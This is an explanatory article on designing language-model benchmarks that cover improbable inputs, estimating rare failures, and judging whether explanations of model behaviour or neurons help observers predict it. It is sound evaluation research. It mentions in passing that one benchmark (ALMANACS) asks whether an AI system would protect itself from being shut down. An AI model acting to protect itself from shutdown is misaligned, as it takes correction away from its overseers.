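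The models did well when the possible event was typical, as with the doctor. They did worse when it was atypical, and worse still when the impossible word was related to the rest of the sentence. In the hardest condition, the possible word was atypical and unrelated to its context while the impossible word was related, as with "guest" and "medication". Every model scored at or below the 50 percent expected from guessing in this condition, in both English and Mandarin.

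Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, at many points during training. As training progressed, accuracy generally rose on the other comparisons, but on the hardest one it never rose above chance, and the larger models tended to get worse.

Difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The sentences differ by a single word, and the people who originally rated the English ones found the impossible events significantly less plausible than the possible ones. Models did better when the possible word was common and the impossible one rare, but typicality and relatedness still had clear effects after Michaelov and colleagues adjusted for word frequency in a regression. The test is small, with 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs per comparison, although the pattern was similar in both languages.

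### Why the two results differ

In FreqBLiMP, both sentences in a pair usually contain the same rare words, so the cost of those words mostly cancels out. In the hardest pairs about events, the correct sentence has the less probable ending, so nothing cancels. These invented figures show the difference, with the surprisal of each whole sentence in bits:

| Correct and wrong endings | Correct sentence | Wrong sentence | Model's choice |
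|---|---|---|---|
| "that man", "those man" | 30 | 36 | Correct, by 6 bits |
| "that procurator", "those procurator" | 50 | 56 | Correct, by 6 bits |
| "by the doctor", "by the stamp" | 25 | 38 | Correct, by 13 bits |
| "by the guest", "by the medication" | 36 | 34 | Wrong, by 2 bits |

The rare noun adds 20 bits to both sentences in the second row and leaves the choice unchanged. In the last row, the increase is much smaller but applies only to the correct sentence. This resembles the effect of output probability in the cipher experiments. Rare material therefore seems to reduce accuracy most when it makes the right answer less probable than a wrong one, or when the answer depends on knowledge of the rare material itself. It has much less effect when a general rule determines the answer and the rare words appear in both sentences.

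The studies also differ in what we can infer from a wrong choice. A grammatical sentence should normally be more probable than the same sentence with an error, but a description of a possible event need not be more probable than a description of an impossible one. People writing about cures mention medication far more often than guests, so a base model that prefers "medication" may be reflecting this association and still contain the information that medicines don't make discoveries. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately measured predictions instead of asking questions, so their results don't show how a chatbot would answer if asked whether the event was possible.

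A model's score can depend heavily on how researchers question it. In FreqBLiMP, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B averaged 58.9 percent when White and Arase compared the probabilities it assigned to the sentences, and 88.3 percent when they asked it whether each sentence was acceptable. A low score from one method may therefore reflect the method more than what the model has learned.

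## Designing benchmarks that cover improbable inputs

How many rare items a benchmark needs depends on what people will use its score for. If a company wants to know how often its customers will get a correct answer, the target distribution is the mix of requests those customers send, and usage logs are the best guide to it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighting the score in each subject by that subject's share of real use. Many benchmarks weight all subjects equally, which understates the error users experience if the language model is less reliable in the subjects they ask about most. In the paper's baseline model, users experience twice the error, measured as a variance, that such a benchmark records.

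A researcher may want to know whether a model has a general skill, such as multiplying any two three-digit numbers. Every valid input then counts, however rarely anyone uses it. All 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers can be listed, so a random sample of them is a sound benchmark. Most language tasks have no such list to sample from.

If a single mistake could do serious harm, the worst case matters more than the average score, and an average can't show the worst case however the benchmark items are weighted. Designers have to find the kind of input on which the model does worst and estimate how often it will occur.

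The imaginary model is 95, 75 and 40 percent accurate on common, uncommon and rare items. Its correct overall score depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The score is 92.3 percent for everyday use, 74.25 percent for the broad skill and 40 percent for the worst kind of item.

### How much the weights matter

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested how much scores and model rankings depend on the weight given to each prompt. They took the results of 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks and changed only these weights.

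One test used 100,000 randomly drawn sets of weights. Scores changed by up to 10 percent on three of the benchmarks and by up to 3 percent on CNN/Daily Mail, which tests news summarisation. The top two models swapped places in about half of the draws on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, but the order of the models almost never changed on CNN/Daily Mail.

The ANLI result is weaker evidence than it seems, because random weights of this kind change a score about as much as a new random sample of prompts would. With ANLI's 1,200 prompts and a score near 60 percent, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points in both cases. The swaps therefore mainly show that the two leading models were nearly tied.

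Weights that systematically favour one kind of prompt can matter more. Ailem and colleagues also grouped prompts that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then reweighted them by group, which moved some models by up to five places. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a model's accuracy varied with how items were sampled, by an average range of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean.

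Designers without usage logs can try to infer the weights from people's preferences between models. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) did this with 4,576 models and six benchmarks. The new weights successfully ranked models that were not used to set them. However, weights that reproduce a ranking may not accurately estimate how often each model is right.

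### Equal numbers from each band

A designer who expects several uses can avoid committing to one mix by using stratified sampling, a survey method that divides a population into groups and samples each group separately. To apply this to text probability, the designer collects many more valid candidates than the benchmark needs and calculates each one's log probability with an open model. The designer then sorts candidates of similar length into bands, such as common, uncommon and rare, and draws the same number at random from each band. If language models write the candidates, using several models reduces the influence of any one of them.

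The benchmark's publisher reports the accuracy in each band, and each user combines these figures to suit their own target. To find the target's shares, the user scores a sample of real requests with the same open model and counts how many fall in each band. If band k has a share uₖ of the target, an accuracy aₖ and nₖ items, then

target score = Σ uₖ aₖ

margin = 1.96 × √(Σ uₖ² aₖ(1 − aₖ) / nₖ)

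Suppose each band of the imaginary benchmark has 200 items and the observed accuracies equal their expected values. The estimate for the broad target is then 0.40 × 95 + 0.35 × 75 + 0.25 × 40, or 74.25 percent, with a margin of about 3 points. The same results give 92.3 percent for the everyday target, with a margin of 2.8 points. The plain average over all 600 items is 70 percent, but publishers should not present it as the headline score because it does not estimate accuracy on either target.

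Other ways of dividing the 600 items give these margins, in percentage points:

| Common, uncommon and rare items | Broad target | Everyday target | Rare band alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 200, 200 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| 480, 90, 30 (the original benchmark's mix) | 5.4 | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| 540, 48, 12 (the everyday mix) | 8.2 | 2.0 | 27.7 |

Using equal numbers of common and rare items makes the estimate for rare items much more precise and reduces precision for the everyday user by less than a point. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes an even split as the standard design when every group needs comparable precision, and uses one to check an automatic judge on 15 answers from each of nine models. *CoEval* (2026), a system that generates custom benchmarks, guarantees a minimum number of items for each combination of attributes such as topic and length.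 It also publishes the actual counts so users can check the coverage.

Removing invalid items can change the mix of difficulty within a band, because the items that pass may be easier than those that fail. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) faced this problem when it rewrote prompts in the styles of different people, since the chance of a successful rewrite depended on the question's difficulty. It grouped the questions by their average score across all models and reweighted the results to match the original mix of difficulty.

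### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot make up for missing items. In a 100-item version of the original benchmark, the five rare items would carry a quarter of the weight for the broad target, so one lucky answer would raise the estimate by 5 points. With no rare items, the results for the other two bands would show only that the broad score lies between 64.25 and 89.25 percent.

Running a model on the same benchmark items more often can't reveal an improvement that falls entirely between them. Sun and colleagues prove this for benchmarks with items spread along a scale of difficulty. If a model improves only within a stretch of the scale no wider than the largest gap between items, the whole improvement may fall inside that gap. No statistical test can then detect it better than chance, however many times researchers repeat the benchmark. If the stretch is wider than the largest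 gap, enough repetition will reveal the improvement. The same reasoning applies to a scale of text probability.

Sun and colleagues also wrote a program that fills gaps by rewriting existing items to a chosen difficulty. Adding three items to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21 to 39 percent. This improves coverage, but three items are far too few to estimate accuracy in a band.

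Reweighting also assumes that the benchmark's items in each band resemble the target's items in that band. If a benchmark's rare items are all obscure place names, a model's accuracy on them may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on rare legal questions. Designers can divide the bands further by subject, but each new division needs its own items.

### Holding out the least likely items

Many datasets contain some improbable inputs, but a random test set mixes them with more probable ones. In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) instead used GPT-2 to calculate the log probability of each input, put the least probable inputs in the test set and trained models on the rest. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on a dataset first, they scored each input with a copy that had not been fine-tuned on it.

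They tried this on three datasets. In Spider, a model must translate questions about databases into the query language SQL. In SNLI, it must judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in BoolQ, it must answer yes-or-no questions about passages.

| Dataset and model | Random test set | Least likely items |
|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% |
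| BoolQ, RoBERTa-large | 84.4% | 79.3% |

Some of the drop on Spider came from length, because many of the least likely questions were long. Godbole and Jia considered using perplexity, but it overcorrected and filled the test set with short questions. They instead grouped questions by length and held out the least likely ones in each group, which reduced the drop for T5-base from 12.6 to 7.3 points.

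When the split was reversed, so that models trained on improbable items and were tested on probable ones, ELECTRA-large scored 96.7 percent on SNLI, higher than on a random test set. A difference between the training and test data therefore does not alone explain the lower scores on improbable items.

The method's main risk is that it selects mislabelled and garbled text, which is often improbable too. If 1 percent of a dataset is garbled and all the garbled items fall in the least likely fifth, a test set made from that fifth would be 5 percent garbled. Godbole and Jia read a model's errors on improbable SNLI items and found that a small fraction had ambiguous or wrong labels. They also found several misspellings, a few of which changed the meaning.

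On the same split of SNLI, ELECTRA-large's accuracy fell by 8.4 points and human accuracy fell by 5.1, so faulty or harder items could explain much of the model's drop. Designers should have people check the rare items especially carefully. They should remove errors but keep text that is only unusual.

Reweighting by the wrong property can mislead, as one of Godbole and Jia's analyses shows. T5-base answered between 62.9 and 92.3 percent of questions correctly on a random Spider set, depending on the difficulty of the SQL query. Godbole and Jia reweighted those accuracies to match the mix of difficulty among the improbable questions, which predicted a score of 77.2 percent. The actual score was 64.8 percent, because accuracy was lower at every level of difficulty. The model tested on the improbable questions had also trained on a different set of questions, so the 12-point error reflects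 both the improbable wording and a lack of training on such wording.

Developers rarely train today's general-purpose models on one dataset at a time, so the training portion of the split matters less now. Ranking items by probability is still useful for selecting a band of rare items, provided the benchmark also includes common items for comparison.

### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that even a large set of unusual items will miss them. A model that fails once in a million requests will fail about ten times a day if it handles ten million requests a day, but a test of 10,000 random requests has a 99 percent chance of finding no failures. If n random trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or about one in 3,300 for 10,000 trials.

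In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center compared methods for estimating how often a random input would make a model choose a particular next token. They used eight kinds of input, such as sequences of English words or pieces of Python code, and selected tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

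Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is an input's original probability and q(x) its new one, then

P(rare output) = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × [1 if the output occurs, otherwise 0]

where the average is over inputs drawn from q. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure, and the new distribution makes each of those inputs 100,000 times as likely. About 100 of 1,000 draws then fail, and each failure counts as 1/100,000. The estimate is 100/1,000 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. Reweighting the bands of a benchmark applies the same correction to groups of inputs.

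Finding a good input distribution q is difficult. One method adjusts the probability of each token in the input separately, according to how much that token raises the model's score for the rare output. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The separate adjustments worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones.

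Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it never finds an input that produces the rare output. Activation extrapolation avoids this by working with activations, the numbers a model calculates internally. The best version runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records the activations just before it chooses each output. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records, or over four billion from 65,000 inputs. The estimate is the share of these records that would produce the rare output.

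ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives an example where this approach should have an advantage. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

In the experiments, both versions of importance sampling were more accurate on average than activation extrapolation. The best version of extrapolation clearly beat random sampling, but a simpler one, based on a bell curve, was barely better than always giving the same estimate.

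These results cover only models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton also drew each input token independently, so the inputs were not normal text. The rare event was always a single token. They point out that a developer could simply block an unwanted token, while the failures people worry about usually involve long responses or a series of actions.

Earlier researchers corrected their estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) developed a scoring method that does not need this correction. They also tested a way to estimate a rare event in stages, much as a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised each kind of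 error. Recombining activations tended to overestimate the rarest events, so it did better when underestimates were heavily penalised. These experiments also used small models and single tokens.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to modern large models and safety-related tasks. The method samples from the original model but repeatedly shifts computation towards partial texts that seem more likely to end in the rare event. It was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling. Model size therefore no longer rules out such estimates, but they still apply only to the situations the researchers chose to sample.

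### Selecting items because models failed them

Benchmark designers often respond to high scores by adding difficult items, but this can make a benchmark understate ability. For example, *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a benchmark in 30 languages that includes the task of deciding whether a sentence contains an error. Professional linguists wrote sentences meant to fool language models. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five panel models misjudged it, and the final set favoured those that the most models had misjudged.

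Burkert and colleagues scored this task with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every judgement is right, 0 for guessing and −1 if every judgement is wrong. They also tested five models on 541 sentences that the linguists had approved but that were not in the benchmark.

| Model | Typical errors | Benchmark sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 | 0.84 |
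| GPT-5.5 High | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.5 High reliably recognises bad grammar in the set of typical errors, but someone who looked only at the benchmark might conclude that it hardly can. But the gap may exaggerate the effect of the selection, because the set of typical errors contained only sentences that had fooled at most one panel model, which favours easy items. Neither set is a random sample of sentences from real documents, so neither measures the accuracy a translator or editor should expect.

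GPT-5.4 did worse than guessing on the benchmark because the selection favoured sentences that similar models had misjudged. A model that makes the same mistakes will get more of these sentences wrong than it would by guessing. The median score across all models was 0.19 on sentences that two panel models had misjudged, 0.00 on those misjudged by three, and −0.35 on those misjudged by four or five.

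Selection also affected the comparison between developers. Burkert and colleagues rescored the models on sentences that would have qualified if a given developer's model had been left off the panel. Relative to other models, Meta's gained 0.11, while DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. Google's and OpenAI's changed by only 0.02 and −0.01, so the choice of panel does not explain GPT-5.5's low score.

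Choosing items that models failed lowers the measured accuracy within each kind of item, so reweighting the kinds cannot correct the bias. Designers who want to estimate accuracy should select items by text probability, without looking at any model's answers. The low-probability items will then include some that models handle well. Selecting for failure is still useful for purposes such as finding weaknesses or distinguishing between strong models that would all score near 100 percent on ordinary items. Burkert and colleagues used it to distinguish between strong models, and they warn that the scores do not describe performance on everyday text.

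### Costs and upkeep

Rare items take more work to produce because they need more checking. M-GATE used three linguists per language, whose reviews eliminated about 17 percent of the candidate sentences. Running the grammar test cost from about 2 cents to $240, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about 790 times as many output tokens at its default setting as at its minimal one.

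Testing each model on fewer items can reduce the cost. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) chooses each item based on the model's previous answers, so that stronger models get harder items. On MMLU, this method used fifty times fewer items than random sampling and still predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark better.

One method for selecting benchmark items favours those that sharply separate strong models from weak ones. It usually avoids items that don't, many of which turned out to be mislabelled, but it could also avoid valid rare items on which success has little to do with general ability. A designer could limit this risk by applying the method separately within each probability band, but would still need a random sample from each band to estimate a model's accuracy on it.

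Once a benchmark is public, its items can enter training data. If the rare items leak and the common ones do not, the score gap between them will shrink even if the model has not become better at handling unusual inputs. Designers should keep unpublished items in every probability band and compare scores on them with scores on the public items.

Burkert and colleagues publish examples but keep the scored sentences private. These sentences could still enter training data, because testing a model means sending them to its developer, and some developers do not promise to exclude them from training. Sending the sentences without their answers limits the damage, but M-GATE does not replace them regularly, so the exposure accumulates. Keeping the sentences private also prevents outsiders from checking them or repeating the test exactly.

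*CoEval* generates new items for every run, which prevents the exact items from leaking in advance. New items can still resemble training data, especially if a language model writes them. The probability bands also go out of date. A puzzle format that was rare when the benchmark appeared may become common once people discuss it online or developers build training tasks from it. Designers should recalculate the probabilities with newer open models or corpora, and give the benchmark a new version number whenever they move items between bands.

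### What the documentation should state

A user can only adapt a score to another purpose if the benchmark's documentation explains how the designers chose and tested the items. It should include:

- the intended use of the score and each band's share of that target
- the model or corpus used to calculate probabilities, whether they refer to inputs, answers or tasks, and the adjustment for length
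- the number of items, accuracy and margin of error in each band
- who or what wrote the items, and whether any model's answers influenced their selection
- the number of candidates that each filter removed from each band, and the results of human checks on the answers
- the prompts, tools and reasoning settings, and how much results varied with wording, since models with the same average can have different accessibility profiles
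- the version, the date and which items are public

The documentation should also warn against comparisons that the benchmark's design does not support. For example, M-GATE's grammar scores can be compared between models within one language but not across languages, because each language has its own sentences, chosen from the hardest available.

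## Judging explanations of model behaviour

Researchers also try to explain why a model behaves as it does, and they need test items to judge their explanations. In a common test, an observer, who may be a person or another language model, reads the explanation and then predicts what the model will do with new inputs. The explanation's simulatability is how well observers can make these predictions.

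People who rely on a model need to anticipate its mistakes, so it is useful to test whether an explanation helps them predict its responses. But observers can often predict well without an explanation. If a model nearly always answers ordinary questions correctly, anyone who knows the correct answers can predict most of its responses. Accurate predictions on ordinary questions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped.

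### The gain over a no-explanation control

Researchers can deal with part of this problem by adding a control, in which observers make the same predictions without the explanation. Then

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The gain still depends on the test inputs. Here are some invented figures for a single explanation:

| Test inputs | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
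|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Unusual | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| 95% typical, 5% unusual | 88.25% | 91.15% | 2.9 points |
| Half typical, half unusual | 72.5% | 83.5% | 11 points |

Readers of the explanation predict better on the mostly typical test than on the evenly mixed one, but the explanation helps them much less on the mostly typical test. A researcher who skipped the control would wrongly conclude that the explanation is more useful on that test.

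Small gains are also hard to detect. With 500 independent predictions in each condition, the 2-point gain has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. The 20-point gain has a margin of about 6 points.

Unusual inputs leave room for a gain but do not guarantee one. The explanation also has to contain information that applies to them.

### Explanations that models give for their answers

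Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation misled the reader, even though the model was right about both birds.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea. In one of their real examples, GPT-4 answered that a sandwich containing bacon would be hard to get in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered no.

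GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the follow-up questions, ten for each explanation in the main task. Observers worked out which answer the explanation implied for each question and discarded questions for which it implied none. Chen and colleagues then calculated two measures from the remaining questions:

precision = share of questions on which the model gave the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

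The explanation "all birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly" because it implies answers to a wider variety of questions, but its precision is low if the model makes exceptions for penguins and ostriches. Across the explanations in the study, generality and precision were almost uncorrelated.

The main task used StrategyQA, a set of yes-no questions that take several steps of reasoning about general knowledge. Guessing would give a precision of 50 percent. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1 percent when it reasoned before answering and 83.9 percent when it explained its answer afterwards. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 77.3 and 76.8 percent.

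These figures have no no-explanation control, but the models' accuracy is a rough substitute. The models answered 75.9 percent of the original questions correctly on average. If the follow-up questions were equally hard, an observer who always predicted the correct answer would have been right about 76 percent of the time. Average precision was 79.8 percent, so the explanations would have added only about 4 points. If the follow-up questions were easier, as model-written items often are, the explanations may have added even less.

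In a second task, the models chose which of two replies to an online post people would prefer. Precision averaged 89.0 percent and task accuracy only 66.7 percent, which suggests a larger gain. But GPT-4 was the observer, and it may have similar preferences to the models it was predicting. If so, it could have predicted many of their choices without help.

Chen and colleagues checked that observers used the explanations by making models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. A misleading explanation can evidently do a lot of harm, but this comparison doesn't measure how much an honest one helps.

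Human ratings of an explanation's correctness and coherence had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.01), although raters agreed with one another moderately well. Training models to produce explanations that people like may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which follow-up questions the models wrote. They recommend that developers and users choose questions to suit their application, which amounts to choosing a target distribution.

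### Questions without a right answer

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without containing any information about the model. If the test questions are about calculus and the model usually gets them right, a good calculus lesson will improve the observer's predictions.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by using questions with no objectively correct answer. In one, a doctor with limited supplies has to choose between saving a group of convicted criminals and a famous pianist. The questions cover 12 topics, including hiring, misinformation and whether an AI system would protect itself from being shut down.

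GPT-4 wrote 6,812 question templates, each with five blanks. For each topic, Mills and colleagues kept 15 templates on which the model's answers varied and a simple statistical predictor did badly. Some phrases for the blanks appeared only in the test questions, so an observer could not succeed just by remembering the answers to similar training questions.

The observer was GPT-4. For each test question, it received the ten most similar training questions and the explained model's probability of answering yes to each. In every condition except the control, each of the ten also came with an explanation. The observer never received an explanation for the test question itself, because that might have given away the answer.

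Mills and colleagues scored the predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so lower scores are better. If the model answers yes with probability y and the observer predicts probability z, the divergence is

y log(y/z) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − z))

With natural logarithms, predicting 60 percent when the true probability is 80 percent scores 0.09. These are the average scores for the two small open models in the study:

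| Explanation given with each example | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own account of its reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The words that received most attention inside the model | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The words that most influenced the answer (integrated gradients) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method reliably beat the control. The similar questions scored slightly better for Flan-Alpaca, but Mills and colleagues reasonably treat a difference of 0.01 as a match.

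The predictions had room to improve, since they were off by 12 to 15 percentage points on average in the control condition. GPT-4 could also use a good explanation. When Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula, a rough description of the formula improved the observer's score from 0.54 to 0.30 (lower is better), and the exact weights improved it to 0.16. The more likely problem is that the explanations of the real models contained little that applied to new cases. For example, the models' accounts of their reasoning were mostly about the details of the question being answered.

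Ten people also made predictions for a sample of the questions. Again, no type of explanation clearly beat the control overall, but some types helped people predict hiring decisions. The automatic test could therefore miss some explanations that help people.

*ALMANACS* does not measure how unusual its questions are. A model wrote the question templates. The blanks account for only 27 percent of the words in an average question, so much of each test question also appears in the training questions. An explanation might help more with inputs that differ more from the examples.

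### Human and model observers

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) repeated the follow-up test on StrategyQA with a control and two kinds of follow-up question. Three models wrote the first kind freely. The second kind were controlled edits of the original question, such as adding background facts, replacing a word with a related one or changing "all" to "some".

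In the human study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written freely by a model (average of three) | 53.3% | 53.0% | −0.3 points |
| Changes an assumption | 36% | 40% | 4 points |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% | 6 points |
| Replaces a word | 76% | 80% | 4 points |
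| Changes a word such as "all" | 82% | 84% | 2 points |
| All types | 61.4% | 63.4% | 2.0 points |

Hong and Roth's human results are too weak to support their conclusion that explanations consistently help people. Each type of question had only 100 predictions per condition. If we treat all 700 predictions as independent, the overall gain of 2 points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.6 points. The explanations also always came second, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

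The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and the volunteer's notes show that they took this to mean GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, which it did not.

The explanations produced no gain on the new, model-written questions, probably because they did not cover what those questions were about. The questions were not too easy to show a gain, since volunteers got barely more than half of them right without an explanation.

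Language models gained far more than people when they acted as observers, but mainly because of the scoring. They could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, whereas the volunteers always had to choose. These are the results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and follow-up questions written by GPT-4:

| Observer | Share of questions guessed | Accuracy when guessing | Overall accuracy |
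|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, without explanation | 56.6% | 84.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-3.5, with explanation | 91.4% | 88.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1, without explanation | 76.8% | 86.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1, with explanation | 91.9% | 88.1% | 80.9% |

GPT-3.5's overall accuracy rose by 33 points, but its accuracy when it guessed rose by only 4 points. If each declined question earned half a point, as a coin toss would on average, the gain would shrink from 33 points to about 16 for GPT-3.5, and from 15 points to about 7 for GPT-4.1. The scoring rule causes this part of the difference between people and models, and changing the test questions would not remove it.

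The 2026 study therefore does little to change the conclusion for human readers. The explanations made people more confident but had little measurable effect on their predictions. The study also gives some reason to think that the choice of follow-up questions matters, but it is too small to establish which kind best reveals a useful explanation. None of the models explained in these three studies was a reasoning model, so the results may not apply to the longer reasoning that newer models write.

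### Explanations of neurons and features

Other explanations describe parts of a model. A neuron is a unit in the network that produces one activation for each input token. If a neuron is active mainly on "Monday", "Tuesday" and similar words, a researcher might explain it as a detector for days of the week. Many researchers suspect that single neurons respond to several concepts, so they also train sparse autoencoders. These are networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time.

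In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored the explanations by simulating activations:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation.
2. A model that has only the explanation reads other passages and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

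This also tests simulatability, but for a neuron's activation instead of a model's answer. For each neuron, Bills and colleagues used five passages that activated it most strongly and five random passages as test items.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, retested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. Only about 0.6 percent of the explanations scored that high. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them in sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, whether or not they fitted the explanation. They then calculated

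precision = share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the neuron

recall = share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the explanation

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence, but did respond to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

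Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues mainly wanted to explain the strongest activations, so the measured recall may somewhat understate how good the original explanations were. The low precision is harder to excuse, because more than a third of the inputs that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron at all.

Huang and colleagues show how such explanations could still have earned high scores. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in one passage in 1,000, there is about a 0.5 percent chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it. The explanation would almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong.

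### The "don't stop" feature

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" is too broad, but it scores highly when the test consists of strongly activating passages and random ones.

In an invented example, a tester takes 50 sentences that strongly activate the feature, all with "don't stop" or "can't stop", and 50 random sentences, none with "stop". An observer who has read the explanation "stop" predicts that the feature will be active on the first 50 and inactive on the rest, and is right every time. The tester then adds 50 sentences that use "stop" outside those two phrases, such as "We met at the bus stop". The observer predicts that the feature will be active on all of them, but it is active on none, so accuracy falls to 100 out of 150, or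 67 percent.

The last row of this table applies the same explanation to a million ordinary sentences, of which 2,000 contain "stop" and 100 activate the feature:

| Test sentences | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strongly activating, 50 random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| The same, plus 50 others with "stop" | 67% | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| One million ordinary sentences | 99.8% | 5% | 100% | 0.22 |

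The perfect score in the first row comes from the choice of items. The test in the last row uses the natural mix of sentences, and its accuracy is high because the feature is nearly always inactive. An observer who always predicted "inactive" would be right 99.99 percent of the time. Even a test on a fair sample of ordinary text should therefore use a measure that works for rare events, such as precision or correlation.

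The sentences missing from the first test are ordinary ones, such as "We met at the bus stop." They are missing because any particular word is rare in a small random sample, and because the other half of the test contains only sentences that activate the feature.

Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific. They trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator would have taken too much compute, so they tested a less demanding method that explains features as short patterns of words. One published example had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

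### Better samples and better measures

A simple improvement is to sort the passages that activate a feature into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest activation, and sample the same number from each. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues did this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The method exposes explanations that fit only the strongest activations. For example, if a feature responds strongly to "don't stop" and weakly to "can't wait", the explanation "don't stop" will have low recall in the weaker groups.

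However, sampling by decile does not reveal that the explanation "stop" is wrong, because every passage that activates the original feature contains "stop", whatever its decile. To find the error, testers have to add passages that fit the explanation but do not activate the feature.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, devised two sanity checks for the measures used to score explanations. Both start from a correct explanation and labels that mark which inputs fit it. The missing labels test removes about half of the positive labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra labels test about doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if the explanation were too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases.

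They applied the checks to neurons and similar units in image and language models. The table gives the share of units for which the score fell noticeably:

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, ordinary sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% |
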